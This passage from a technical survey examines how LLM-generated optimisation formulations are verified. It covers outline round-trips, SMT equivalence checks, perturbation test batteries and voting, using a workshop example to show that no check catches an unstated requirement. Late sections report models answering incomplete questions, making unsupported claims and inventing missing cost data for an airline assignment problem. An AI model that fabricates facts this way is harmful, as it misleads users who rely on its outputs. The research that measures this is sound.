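When the description gives no sign that a requirement is missing, warning about the omission is as hard for a check as supplying the requirement. Suppose 100 workshop owners send the same message about tables and chairs, and five of them have orders for tables. A check that reads only the message cannot tell these five from the other 95, so if it rejects the plan for 20 chairs to protect the five, it must on average reject it at the same rate for everyone else. The claim that no automated check can catch a misformulation caused by omission holds in full only for unsignalled requirements like this one and for checks that read only the text. If the description has a visible gap, a check can warn about it but cannot supply what is missing.

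A developer could have the system ask every workshop owner about standing orders, whatever the message contains. This would help the owner with the five tables, but only if the developer had thought of standing orders when writing the questions. It would not help an owner who has to keep a bench free for repairs, because a question about standing orders doesn't cover that.

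## Back-translation and agreement among formulations

Most pipelines get no further input from the workshop owner. They compare the formulation with her message or with other formulations built from the same message. These comparisons catch many translation errors, and sometimes an omission that any trained modeller would fill, but none of them catches the missing order for five tables.

### A round trip in Opt-Verifier

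Translators sometimes check a text by having a colleague translate it back into the original language. *Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with formulations. It compares outlines of a problem rather than full prose. Each outline has three levels: the general type of problem, the variant of that type, and the particular constraints. The check takes four steps, each a separate call to an LLM.

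1. Read the description and write an outline of the problem, S.
2. Read the description and S, and write the formulation.
3. Read the formulation alone and write an outline of it, S̃.
4. Compare S̃ with S, and return a verdict with a comment on any differences.

If the outlines differ, another call uses the comment to revise the formulation. The two outlines for the workshop might look like this.

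| | S, from the owner's message | S̃, from the formulation |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Integer programming | Integer programming |
| Variant | Choosing what to produce | Choosing a mix of two products |
| Constraints | Work must fit into the hours available; whole tables and chairs | Total hours within a limit; whole, non-negative quantities |
| Goal | Highest profit | Highest total profit |

The comparison correctly finds no error in the translation. The order for five tables is not in the message, so it isn't in S. It isn't in the formulation either, so it can't appear in S̃. If the LLM had dropped the 40-hour limit, S would contain a constraint that S̃ lacks, and the fourth step should report it.

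An outline can also contain more than the description states, which is a strength. One test problem is to find how much water can flow from one reservoir to another through a network of canals, given the capacity of each canal. An LLM working without an outline left out the rule that the water entering an intermediate reservoir must equal the water leaving it. When the researchers had the LLM name the type of problem first, it identified a maximum flow problem and produced the standard model, including the missing rule, which follows from general knowledge even though the user never stated it.

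No standard model includes this particular order for five tables. The prompt for the first step contains a question about implicit constraints, so an LLM might suggest that customers may have placed orders. But it would have no order quantity to use, and under the prompt for writing the formulation, it is not allowed to define new parameters.

When Liu and colleagues switched off the outline comparison, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 91.5% on NL4Opt and from 45% to 29% on IndustryOR. In tests on real LLM mistakes, the comparison detected 89% of the wrong objectives and 83% of the wrong variables, but only 67% of the faulty constraints. It doesn't check numbers, because an outline describes only relationships. A formulation with 4 hours per chair instead of 2 would therefore pass the comparison, so Opt-Verifier relies on a separate check of the solver's answer to find such mistakes.

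In another experiment, the researchers wrote a correct formulation of each of 30 IndustryOR problems by hand, then made nine damaged copies of it by deleting or rewriting parts. They compared an outline of each version with an outline of the correct one. Precision ranged from 92% on easy problems to 83% on hard ones. The reference was an expert's formulation, whereas in ordinary use it is S, which an LLM wrote from the description. An expert who knew about the five tables would have included them in the reference, so the comparison could have caught the omission.

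Liu and colleagues also propose analyzing the outline comparison with mutual information. A close match between S and S̃ suggests that the formulation preserved the content of S. But both outlines derive from the owner's description, so by the data processing inequality they can't contain more information about what she wants than the description does. The analysis could rule out omissions only if it used her intent as the reference, and the system has no access to that.

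A round trip can also go wrong when the original text is complete. Opt-Verifier takes its idea from dual learning, which trains two machine translators together, one for each direction. One translator may get a sentence wrong and the other may turn the wrong version back into the original, so the round trip looks perfect. *Dual Learning* (2020) argues that this is unlikely when the translators train together. That is mildly reassuring about translation errors, although Opt-Verifier uses prompted LLMs that weren't trained together. The argument doesn't apply to the table order, where both halves of the round trip are accurate and the original text is incomplete.

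### Checks at every stage in TriVAL

A check on the finished formulation may miss an LLM's initial misunderstanding of the problem, because the mathematics and the code can agree with each other and with that misunderstanding. *TriVAL* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks three intermediate results: a specification of the problem in words, the formulation, and the code. The system builds and judges each one in turn, and revises it if necessary.

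The specification lists the facts in the description, the ambiguities that could change the formulation, and the interpretation adopted for each. For the workshop, the facts are the profits, the hours per item, the 40-hour limit and the goal. The system might list one ambiguity, whether a half-finished table counts, and adopt the interpretation that it doesn't.

The validator then checks whether the facts are complete, correct and free of unsupported additions, whether the ambiguities matter, and whether the interpretations are consistent with the description. The workshop specification passes all these checks, because "complete" here means that it includes everything in the message. Next, TriVAL drafts several formulations, selects one and checks it against the description and the specification. The validator can request a partial revision or a fresh start. Finally, the system runs the code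 and checks it against the description and the formulation. None of these stages gives the system a reason to add T ≥ 5.

Even if the system correctly guessed that the user wanted an order for at least five tables and included it among the facts, the validator should reject it as an unsupported addition. This rule is sensible because LLMs do invent facts, but it also means that the check follows the description when the description and the intent differ.

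The routing request from the previous section suits TriVAL better, because it doesn't say whether the courier must return to the depot, and the specification should list ambiguities of this kind. But the system then resolves the ambiguity from context and the usual modelling conventions, and can do so without telling the dispatcher. The validator checks only that the choice is consistent with the text, and either choice would be.

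Fang and colleagues report the largest gains on the hardest problems, and they built a new benchmark of 150 combinatorial problems to show this. A method aimed at translation errors should help most on such problems, because an LLM has more chances to make these errors over a long chain of difficult steps.

### Exact comparison in ORSMT

Opt-Verifier and TriVAL both rely on an LLM's judgement that two things match. *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaces part of this judgement with proof. Pipelines often produce a formulation both as written mathematics and as code, and the two versions can differ. ORSMT runs three checks to compare them, using a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether any values can meet a given set of logical and arithmetical conditions.

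```
Does the written model allow a plan that the code forbids?
Does the code allow a plan that the written model forbids?
Do the two rank any pair of plans differently?
```

If every answer is no, and at least one plan is feasible, the written model and the code define the same problem. If an answer is yes, the solver supplies an example. Suppose the written model has the correct 2 hours per chair but the code has 4. A plan for 11 chairs takes 22 hours in the written model and 44 in the code, so the answer to the first question is yes. If the code had instead swapped the profits on tables and chairs, the answer to the third question would be yes, because one table would earn more than one chair in the written model but less in the code.

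The queries cover every possible plan, including those nobody thought to test. They work for models built from linear expressions. With a limit of ten seconds per problem, the SMT solver reached a decision on 94.6% of the problems in the study.

Exact comparison finds differences that don't show up in the solver's answer. In one IndustryOR problem about making boats, planes, trains and trucks, an LLM's mathematical formulation required at least as many planes as boats, but its code required at least as many boats as planes. The best plan was 89 trains and nothing else, which satisfies both rules, so both versions gave the benchmark's answer of 623. ORSMT found that the mathematics allowed a plan with one plane and no boats, while the code forbade it. ORSMT can make the two match perfectly by rewriting either one, but deciding which rule is right requires the problem text.

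For this reason ORSMT also extracts requirements from the text, links each one to its source, and checks whether the formulation allows a plan that violates it. A problem about tour packages shows how this differs from comparing the mathematics with the code. The task is to find the cheapest combination of four packages that meets two capacity limits and two minimum quality standards. A small LLM left both quality standards out of the mathematics and the code, so the best plan was to run no tours, at a cost of zero. The mathematics and the code also differed on a capacity limit. Fixing that difference made them match exactly, but the best plan was still to run no tours. The solver chose 34 packages of one kind and 43 of another, at a cost of 16,300, only after the quality standards had been restored from the text.

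In the workshop example, the same method can prove that every plan the formulation allows fits into 40 hours. It cannot prove anything about an order for five tables, because that requirement can't be derived from any sentence in the message. When a benchmark publishes a reference formulation, ORSMT can take its list of requirements from there. Zhang and colleagues point out that even this check "does not independently recover the author's intent".

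### More matches than correct answers

To test ORSMT, Zhang and colleagues ran each of 3,034 problems from 12 benchmarks through six sizes of Qwen2.5, an open family of LLMs from 2024, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each of the 18,204 outputs should have contained a written model and a program, but many lacked one or the other. The researchers then repaired the outputs and counted again.

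| Share of the 18,204 outputs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Written model and code match | 43.2% | 88.2% |
| Correct answer | 27.1% | 40.2% |
| Both | 25.2% | 40.2% |

Matches rose by 45 percentage points, but outputs that were both matched and correct rose by only 15. Even before the repairs, an exact match was weak evidence of a correct answer, since only 4,588 of the 7,867 matching outputs (58%) were correct. After the repairs, 7,308 of 16,053 (46%) were correct.

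The share fell because ORSMT creates most of its new matches by generating one version of a formulation from the other. It can generate new code directly from the mathematics when the code is missing or disagrees with it, or generate the mathematics from the code when there is no usable mathematics. This step uses no LLM and added 7,857 matches, but the generated version reproduces any mistakes in its source.

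For the smallest Qwen model, such copying raised the match rate from 25.0% to 93.4%, above the 67.7% that the largest model achieved without repairs. Yet in the final results, the smallest model had 684 correct answers after repair, while the largest had 1,453 before any repair. Adding ORSMT to OptiMind, a system trained specifically for optimisation, also raised the match rate much more than the share of correct answers. Matches rose from 74.3% to 96.8%, and correct answers from 62.1% to 62.8%.

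These figures show that two versions of a formulation can be provably identical and still be wrong, even when the description contains everything needed to get it right. They don't measure how often users leave things out, because benchmark descriptions are meant to be complete. A wrong answer usually comes from a translation error, or sometimes from a fault in the benchmark itself. A newer LLM would probably make far fewer translation errors.

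Zhang and colleagues also ran Opt-Verifier's outline comparison on the same outputs. It flagged 86.9% of those in which the mathematics and the code provably disagreed, but it also flagged 58.2% of those in which they matched. Some of the warnings about matching outputs may have been justified, because Opt-Verifier compares a formulation with the description, and many of the matching outputs gave wrong answers. When the researchers let Opt-Verifier revise all the outputs, the number of correct answers rose from 4,931 to 7,070, although 511 answers that had been right became wrong.

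The wording of the request can greatly change the results of a comparison with the text. In another part of the study, an LLM compared 1,452 formulations, 576 of which had led to wrong answers, with their descriptions. When the researchers asked for one overall judgement, the LLM flagged only 11 of the 576. When they asked it to go through every constraint, variable and objective term and quote the sentence behind each constraint, it flagged 410, but it also flagged 373 of the 876 formulations that had given correct answers. A thorough comparison finds more translation errors but also raises many more false alarms, and it still can't check the number of tables against the description if the description doesn't mention five tables.

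### Counting agreement among formulations

A pipeline can check whether formulations agree by running one LLM five times on the same description or by running five different LLMs on it. The simplest way to count votes is to solve every formulation and group those with the same optimal value.

ORSMT includes a voting option. For each of the 1,905 outputs in which the mathematics and the code provably disagreed, the researchers generated five new programs, one without randomness and four with it. They grouped the programs that passed the required checks by value and adopted a result from the largest group if it had at least two members. Voting made 50.9% of the outputs both matched and correct, slightly more than the 49.6% achieved by the best single-attempt method.

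Votes by value can also count different formulations as the same. Zhang and colleagues altered thousands of formulations, for example by deleting a constraint or changing a coefficient, and used exact queries to identify 10,781 whose meaning had changed. Comparing optimal values missed 43.8% of these changes, and 53.5% of those that deleted a constraint. A constraint affects the optimal value only if it excludes every plan that would otherwise be best, so a vote by value may be unanimous even when the formulations contain different constraints.

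Researchers have developed stricter tests of whether two formulations are equivalent. EquivaMap looks for a mapping between the two formulations' variables, and ORGEval compares graphs of how each formulation's variables and constraints are connected. Graph comparison can reject equivalent formulations because their structures differ. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, one such comparison caught all 562 changed formulations but also rejected 499 of 787 that were provably equivalent. A better equivalence test makes the vote count more accurate, but it can't detect a requirement missing from every formulation. For example, five formulations of the workshop message would all lack T ≥ 5.

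### What a unanimous vote is worth

The value of agreement depends on why the formulations agree. Of the 100 dispatchers in the earlier example, 60 want the courier to return to the depot and 40 don't. Suppose five LLMs all include a return in their formulations because textbook routing problems normally have one. The formulations agree on every request and are right for 60 of the 100 dispatchers, which is no better than one LLM would do alone.

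Now suppose that each LLM matched the dispatcher's intent 80% of the time, and that their mistakes were independent. The probability that all five are right is 0.8 multiplied by itself five times, or 0.32768. The probability that all five are wrong is 0.2 multiplied by itself five times, or 0.00032. When they agree, the chance that they are right is

```
0.32768 / (0.32768 + 0.00032) = 99.9%
```

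This calculation makes voting attractive, but it cannot apply to the dispatchers. An LLM that reads only these requests can match the intent at most 60% of the time, not 80%.

Random sampling doesn't help either. Suppose the five LLMs make separate random choices, each with a 0.8 probability of requiring a return. In about a third of cases they all require a return, and 60% of those formulations are right, as before. Agreement is evidence only if the choices depend on the user's intent and the mistakes are independent.

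Voting is better suited to translation errors, because the text determines the right formulation and an LLM may well find it 80% of the time. But even a few shared mistakes make agreement much less reliable. Suppose that 10% of descriptions contain a phrase that misleads all five LLMs in the same way, and that on the rest each LLM is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. All five are then right on 29.5% of descriptions and agree on a wrong answer on 10.0%. A unanimous answer therefore has about a 75% chance of being right, compared with 99.9% if no descriptions contained such a phrase.

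Different LLMs probably make many of the same mistakes. The six LLMs in the study by Councilman and colleagues all copied the file from the wrong machine, and LLMs from different companies learn from much the same textbooks. However, there appears to be no published count of how often different LLMs fill a gap in an optimisation request in the same way, so a developer can't tell whether agreement among five LLMs is much stronger evidence than one LLM's answer.

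### Disagreement as a warning

Disagreement among formulations is often more informative than agreement. The IndustryOR problem about products A and B, for example, has four readings with four different maximum profits. If five formulations of it gave three different profits, a person would have good reason to reread the description. She et al. mention semantic entropy, a general method based on this idea, which groups an LLM's answers by meaning and uses the spread among the groups to detect unreliable answers.

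How often a visible gap causes disagreement depends on how strongly the LLM prefers one reading. If it requires a return with probability q each time, five attempts will include both readings with probability

```
1 − q⁵ − (1 − q)⁵
```

| Probability of requiring a return | Chance that five attempts disagree |
|---|---|
| 50% | 94% |
| 80% | 67% |
| 95% | 23% |
| 99% | 5% |

Repeated attempts by an LLM with a strong default interpretation will therefore rarely reveal the gap, even if 40 in 100 dispatchers want something else. The split among the attempts shows how often the LLM chooses each interpretation, which may be quite different from how many dispatchers want each one. The workshop order is an extreme case because an LLM has almost no tendency to write T ≥ 5 unprompted, so repeated attempts won't differ on it.

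Disagreement can also have causes that don't concern the user, such as a careless mistake in one formulation. Exact queries like those in ORSMT help distinguish these from gaps in the description because they produce a specific plan that one formulation allows and another forbids. If the description settles whether that plan is acceptable, the difference is a translation error. If it doesn't, the pipeline has found a gap and has a concrete example of it. A majority vote discards this information, since a three-to-two vote and a five-to-zero vote lead to the same output.

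### Several readings and several people

Asking five LLMs to read one message is quite different from asking several people to describe the problem. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the workshop owner forgets to mention the table order. Five readings of her message leave that chance at 30%. If her assistant and her bookkeeper also describe the problem, and each independently has the same chance of forgetting, the probability that all three leave the order out is

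```
0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%
```

She and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 one, two or three descriptions of the same optimisation problem, each with errors inserted. The model first had to reconcile the descriptions, then formulate the problem and solve it. It was most accurate with three descriptions and substantially less accurate with fewer. The researchers attribute the advantage to redundancy, since one description may preserve information that another has lost or distorted.

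The argument about text-only checks still applies to each message separately, but the second and third messages add new evidence about the problem and can expose an error that no single message would reveal. If the owner writes that she has 40 hours and the assistant writes 48, a reader knows to check the figures and may suspect that someone forgot the Saturday shift.

Real colleagues would probably help less than the inserted errors suggest. People who work together tend to take the same things for granted, and the table order is so routine that all three might leave it out. If they always left it out together, the chance of missing it would stay at 30%, just as with five readings by LLMs. A customer or a new employee might be a better third source than the bookkeeper because they are less likely to share the owner's habits. She and colleagues note that collecting several accounts can be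 costly, so they focus on working from one description and recognising when to ask its author for more.

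## Checks on the solution and on the model's behaviour

A pipeline can also use the solver to look for mistakes. The simplest checks examine the answer the solver returned. Others change a number from the description, solve again and compare the new answer with the original, which can reveal faults that did not affect the original answer. But the plan for 20 chairs passes both kinds of check.

### Does it run, and is the answer optimal?

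*ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) begins with four basic checks. The code must compile, it must finish within 60 seconds, and the solver must not report "infeasible" or "unbounded". The fourth check compares the optimal value with a bound from duality, a standard way to prove a limit on how good any plan could be.

In the workshop, chairs earn 15 euros per hour and tables earn no more than that, so 40 hours of work can earn at most 40 × 15 = 600 euros. The plan for 20 chairs earns exactly that, fits into 40 hours and uses whole numbers, so it passes all four checks. The proof is sound for the formulation, but the formulation leaves out the order for five tables.

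These checks are weak even when the description is complete. If the solver finds no feasible plan, ReLoop identifies a small set of conflicting constraints and passes it to the LLM, which makes the code much easier to repair. On the 190 retail problems, Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's leading model, initially produced a feasible solution 72.1% of the time and a correct one 22.6% of the time. With all of ReLoop's features, it produced a feasible solution every time and a correct one 31.1% of the time, so more than two-thirds of its final answers were feasible but wrong.

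### Flagging an answer that barely moves

ReLoop's next layer tests whether the constraints in the description affect the formulation. An LLM lists up to ten constraints from the description, along with the number each one depends on. ReLoop then changes that number drastically, multiplying a capacity by 0.001 or a minimum requirement by 100, and solves again. If the optimal value changes by less than 5%, ReLoop treats the constraint as probably missing and asks the LLM to repair the code. A change of 5–30% counts as uncertain, and a larger change or an infeasible result counts as a pass. ReLoop tests costs and revenues similarly.

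In the workshop, 40 hours becomes 0.04 hours, which isn't enough for a single chair. The profit drops from 600 euros to zero, so the formulation passes.

On the MAMO-Complex problems, this layer raised Claude's accuracy from 75.4% to 79.8%, correcting 11 wrong answers and making 2 correct ones wrong. It did not change strict accuracy on the retail problems. Lian and colleagues explain that the remaining retail mistakes mostly concerned the structure of the whole problem, and the solution to a coherent model of the wrong problem can still change plausibly when a number changes.

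The 5% rule also produces false alarms. Suppose the workshop owner had added that she has wood for at most 8 table tops. A correct formulation includes T ≤ 8, but the best plan is still 20 chairs. When ReLoop reduces the 8 to 0.008, the profit stays at 600 euros, just as it would if the LLM had left the constraint out.

Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, found this problem in their own case about a bakery chain choosing which of three depots to open. The best plan keeps one depot closed, so reducing that depot's capacity doesn't change the cost, and a test like ReLoop's flags the model even though it is correct. They prove that adjusting the threshold can't solve the problem, because the test flags some correct models at any threshold above zero and flags nothing at zero.

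### The role of each number

Li and Hai replace the threshold with rules from optimisation theory. Each number in a description has a role, such as a capacity, requirement, cost or reward, and that role limits how the optimal value can change when the number does. The workshop message contains five numbers.

| Number in the message | Role | If it rises, the best profit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 euros per table | Reward | cannot fall |
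| 4 hours per table | Rate of use | cannot rise |
| 30 euros per chair | Reward | cannot fall |
| 2 hours per chair | Rate of use | cannot rise |
| 40 hours | Capacity | cannot fall |

Li and Hai call a formulation *role-faithful* if it maximises or minimises as the text says and uses each number only in the place its role implies. A capacity, for instance, may appear only as the upper limit of one constraint. They prove that every role-faithful formulation passes their tests, so a formulation that fails one is not role-faithful. Running the tests doesn't require knowing the right answer. The full set takes about 25 solver runs for a typical benchmark problem, or 0.014 seconds in total.

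A *direction test* changes one number slightly and checks that the optimal value doesn't move the wrong way. With 42 hours instead of 40, the workshop can make 21 chairs and earn 630 euros. The profit can't fall, because every plan that fits into 40 hours also fits into 42. It may stay the same, though. With 41 hours, the best plan is still 20 chairs, since the extra hour isn't enough for another. Raising the profit on a chair from 30 to 35 euros raises the total to 700. A higher chair profit can't lower the total, because it makes each plan with chairs more profitable and leaves the others unchanged. In one of Li and Hai's examples of a failed test, raising a budget from 200 to 401 worsened the objective from 3,540 to 3,890.

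A *limit test* makes an activity so expensive, or so demanding of some resource, that the solver should abandon it. The result must then match what the solver gives when the activity is removed from the formulation. If a chair took a million hours, the workshop could make only tables, and the best profit would be 500 euros. Fixing the number of chairs at zero also gives 500, so the formulation passes. If the LLM had applied the chair's hours to tables and the table's hours to chairs, raising the chair's hours to a million would rule out tables instead, and the solver would make 10 chairs for 300 euros. Fixing chairs at zero in the same formulation would give 20 tables at 2 hours each, for 1,000 euros, and the difference between the two profits would reveal the swap.

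Another limit test checks for infeasibility. If setting a capacity to zero, or a requirement to a very large number, makes a reference formulation infeasible, a correct candidate must become infeasible too. Li and Hai run this test only after the solver confirms that the reference is infeasible, which avoids ReLoop's mistake with slack capacities. But the test needs a trusted reference, which users don't normally have.

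An *exchange test* swaps all the numbers belonging to two similar activities. For tables and chairs, which share 40 hours, it swaps the profit and the hours per item. After the swap, a table earns 30 euros and takes 2 hours, while a chair earns 50 and takes 4. The best plan is now 20 tables, but the profit must still be 600 euros because only the names have changed.

### How the battery performed

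Li and Hai tested the battery on 326 reference models built from the expert annotations of NL4OPT. They then made 6,947 faulty versions of these models by introducing 11 types of error, such as deleting a constraint or reversing its direction. They also ran their own implementation of ReLoop's threshold test on the same models.

| Version tested | Battery with a reference | Battery without a reference | Threshold test |
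|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |
| Maximise and minimise switched | 100.0% | 100.0% | 56.4% |
| Constraint reversed | 73.3% | 49.6% | 63.6% |
| Constraint deleted | 42.9% | 0.0% | 86.8% |
| Term dropped from the objective | 44.2% | 19.9% | 89.8% |
| One number used at ten times its size | 38.8% | 38.5% | 78.4% |
| Whole objective doubled | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |
| Redundant constraint added | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |

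The percentages are the share of models each method flagged. The threshold test finds many more errors than the battery, but it also flags more than half of the undamaged models, so a user who followed its warnings would often repair a model that already worked. The battery's warnings are more reliable, but it misses many faults.

With a reference, the battery detected 56.1% of the 3,361 core errors, which were the first four kinds of damage in the table and limits swapped between constraints. Some tests guarantee detection only under certain conditions, such as a plan remaining feasible without the activity in question. Li and Hai examined such conditions for five kinds of error, and the battery detected 70.0% of the errors that met them and 23.5% of those that didn't. These errors are a different set from the core errors, so the conditions don't account for the difference between 56.1%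 and 70.0%.

The battery also caught some faults that leave the optimal value unchanged. Of 5,545 faulty models, 1,321 still had the right optimal value, so scoring by value would have passed them all. The battery flagged 40.4% of those 1,321 models.

The 54.9% false-alarm rate is for the threshold rule, and ReLoop itself limits the harm from false alarms by undoing any repair that moves the objective by more than 4%. When Zhang and colleagues ran ReLoop in their comparison of written models with code, it flagged only 9.5% of the pairs that provably disagreed and 0.4% of those that matched. A matching pair may still misrepresent the description, so the 0.4% is not a false-alarm rate in Li and Hai's sense. But the difference between 0.4% and 54.9% is large enough that the implementation and the choice of problems probably contribute to it too.

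### When an LLM assigns the roles

Li and Hai knew from annotations what role each number played in the reference models. In ordinary use, an LLM has to work this out from the description, and its mistakes can make the battery flag correct formulations. To measure this, Li and Hai had Qwen2.5-7B generate formulations of NL4OPT problems. The battery flagged 155 of the 562 that had the right optimal value. An LLM and human auditors reviewed these and found that 119 (76.8%) were faithful to the text and had been flagged because of wrong role labels. For example, the LLM that assigned the roles had labelled some hourly or per-unit rates as capacities. Only 5 flags correctly identified a violation of a number's role. The remaining 31 were on formulations that were wrong for some other reason.

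This weakens the claim that a violation proves a fault. The proof shows that the formulation and the assigned roles disagree, and either could be wrong. Li and Hai therefore tried skipping a test whenever the formulation used a number in a different kind of place than its label implied. False alarms on formulations with the right value fell from 155 to 13, but the share of wrong formulations that the battery caught also fell, from 27.6% to 15.9%.

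They also compared the battery with majority voting by optimal value, using eight formulations that Qwen2.5-7B generated for each problem. They first used the battery to remove every formulation that failed a test, then took a majority vote over the rest.

| Share of problems answered correctly | NL4OPT | MAMO-Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 39.3% | 43.6% |
| Vote after the battery | 36.4% | 42.4% |
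| Vote after the battery with fewer false alarms | 41.0% | 42.2% |
| Vote after the threshold test | 37.7% | 29.8% |
| Best possible choice among the eight | 50.6% | 56.7% |

The differences between majority voting and either version of the battery were not statistically significant. With a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-flash, all three methods reached 83.2% on NL4OPT. So the battery does little to help a pipeline choose an answer, but it does provide evidence about a particular formulation, since each failed test shows the number involved and the rule that the answer broke.

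An LLM can find more faults than the battery by reading the formulation. On a set of 132 damaged and 60 undamaged models, a majority vote over five judgements by DeepSeek-V4-flash caught 93.2% of the damaged models and wrongly rejected 11.7% of the undamaged ones. The battery caught 47.7% and rejected no undamaged models, though Li and Hai had chosen those from models that passed it. They suggest using both, putting the battery's findings first and treating the LLM's judgements as advice.

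### Faults the battery cannot detect

Li and Hai also prove that their tests cannot detect certain faults. If a formulation multiplies the objective by a positive number, every optimal value changes in proportion and all the tests still pass. For instance, the LLM might count profits in cents but report the total in euros. The solution would still be 20 chairs, so Li and Hai regard such errors as harmless, but the owner would be told to expect a profit of 60,000 euros instead of 600.

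The tests also miss any added constraint that has no effect at the tested values. Suppose the LLM invented a limit of 500 chairs. The solutions in the workshop tests never include more than 21 chairs, so the limit would go unnoticed until the owner reused the formulation for a much larger factory.

In practice, the most important error these checks miss is a consistent unit error in one number. The earlier translation error, in which a chair took 4 hours instead of 2, could have arisen because the formulation doubles whatever figure the message gives for a chair's hours. The solution is then 10 tables, with a profit of 500 euros. More available hours still never lower the profit, and a longer time per chair never raises it. Setting a chair's time to a million hours gives the same result with or without the doubling, so every test that changes one number passes.

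The exchange test can catch this error. After the swap, the formulation gives tables a profit of 30 euros and 2 hours each, but doubles the 4 hours now assigned to chairs. The best plan is then 20 tables for 600 euros. Since the profit was 500 euros before the swap, the formulation fails the test. In the experiment, almost all detections of a number ten times too large came from exchange tests. But these tests apply only to activities with matching roles and constraints. If the owner had mentioned her order for five tables, tables would have a constraint that chairs lack, and the doubled hours could go undetected.

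### No number to vary

The battery fails to detect the missing order for a different reason. None of the five numbers in the message is a minimum number of tables, so a test has nothing to change. ReLoop has the same problem. Its prompt for listing constraints mentions minimum requirements, and an LLM might guess that the workshop has orders, but the data contain no order quantity for the test to multiply.

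The tests can't even distinguish the formulation the owner received from the one she needs, as the results of four of them show.

| Change | Without the order | With T ≥ 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | €600 | €550 |
| 42 hours instead of 40 | €630 | €580 |
| Chair profit of €35 instead of €30 | €700 | €600 |
| 5 hours per table instead of 4 | €600 | €460 |
| A million hours per chair | €500 | €500 |

Every change has the effect that the number's role requires, and in the last row both formulations give the same profit as they would with chairs fixed at zero. Both are role-faithful, because the definition restricts how a formulation uses the stated numbers and allows other constraints with fixed values. A reference that an expert wrote from the message alone would make matters worse. It would treat tables and chairs as interchangeable, so the exchange test would apply to both formulations. The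 swap would raise the profit of the formulation with T ≥ 5 from 550 to 600 euros, and the battery would flag it even though it is the one that suits the owner.

Li and Hai prove that their tests detect some omitted constraints with certainty, but the guarantee depends on what the text states. Suppose the owner had written that she must deliver at least five tables. The 5 would then be a requirement, and the reference would include T ≥ 5. Raising the 5 to 1,000 would make the reference infeasible, since 1,000 tables take 4,000 hours. A formulation without the constraint would still return 20 chairs, which would prove the omission. In the experiment, the tests caught all 270 deleted constraints for which the solver had confirmed that the reference became infeasible.

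Without a reference, the battery caught none of the deleted constraints, because its only source for the problem's structure was the candidate, which no longer contained them. Li and Hai's pipeline has a simpler safeguard that should catch some of these cases. An LLM first lists the quantities in the description, and the pipeline rejects any formulation that leaves one out. For example, it would reject a formulation that omitted a stated order for five tables.

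The tests can miss even a stated rule if it has no number of its own. The bakery description says that a depot can ship goods only if it is open. When Li and Hai deleted the constraint enforcing this rule for one depot, the cost fell from $2,760 to $2,150, because the new plan used the depot without including the $610 cost of opening it. The battery did not flag the error. A careful comparison with the text could still reveal it, but could not reveal the missing order, which the text doesn't mention. The owner might notice, though, that the plan contains no tables.

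## Filling gaps without asking

None of these checks gives the workshop owner her five tables, so a pipeline that doesn't ask her has to guess what she left out. Its guesses may be better than expected, because LLMs have learned from a lot of text about workshops. Guessing also saves her the time she would spend answering questions.

### How often models guess right

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often LLMs meet requirements that a prompt doesn't state. They drew up 20 requirements, such as a reminder about visas, for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, explaining code and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of these, and the researchers checked whether the output also met the other ten. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for formatting, where most users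 want much the same thing, but only 22.9% for requirements that apply only in some situations, such as weather warnings.

The choice of requirements probably made guessing look better than it would with the workshop order. GPT-4o collected them from published prompts, its own ideas about what might go wrong, and the mistakes of smaller models. The researchers then dropped any that were too specific. The list therefore consists of things many developers might want, and it would never have included an order for five tables.

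A model that guesses correctly today may not do so after an update. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy after an update, almost twice the share for stated ones. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. Similarly, a dispatcher whose pipeline had always assumed that vehicles return to the depot might get routes without the return trip, even though her request hadn't changed.

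The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025, but explicit requirements still make a large difference to newer ones. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), a study of how LLMs reason about preferences, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra often chose the right kind of response but left out required content. Its score on a content check rose from 50.79% to 94.40% when the prompt stated the requirements. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) reports that models given underspecified financial questions tended to fill in a missing fact with a default, although some of the failures it describes did not occur with GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash.

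Models also answer many questions that they would do better to ask about. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) removed the thing each question referred to and gave the incomplete questions to five models. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time and answered the rest. In the 469 cases where a model answered both the complete and the incomplete version of a question, it got only the complete version right in 97 and only the incomplete version right in 20.

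Developers can easily discourage guessing. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, received reference material that covered only part of each question. It made unsupported claims for 71% of the parts the material didn't cover. Adding a one-sentence instruction to stay within the material reduced this to zero.

*Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* tested whether better instructions could make the guesses more accurate, using prompt optimisers, which are programs that rewrite an LLM's instructions to raise its score. On school mathematics problems with a necessary fact removed, GPT-4.1-mini initially declined to answer 94.6% of the time and got 1.1% right, compared with 96.4% right on the complete problems. After one optimiser had rewritten the instructions, it declined 15.8% of the time but still got only 1.2% right. The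 loss was much smaller on medical questions, where the model got 87.7% right from a patient's initial details and 98.6% from the full record. Medical knowledge was presumably enough to answer most of the medical questions, whereas nothing in a school mathematics problem reveals a missing number, so a newer, stronger model couldn't work it out either.

### Invented costs for an airline

The best evidence that LLMs invent data for optimisation problems comes from researchers who found this useful. While cleaning benchmarks for *OptiMind*, Zhang and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's o-series reasoning models made up reasonable values for missing data when writing a formulation.

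One OptMATH problem asks for the cheapest way to assign six types of aircraft to seven routes. This requires 42 costs, but the text gives only three. For the first aircraft it gives 3,778 and 3,344 on the first two routes, and the completed row reads

```
3778, 3344, 3555, 3666, 3777, 3888, 3999
```

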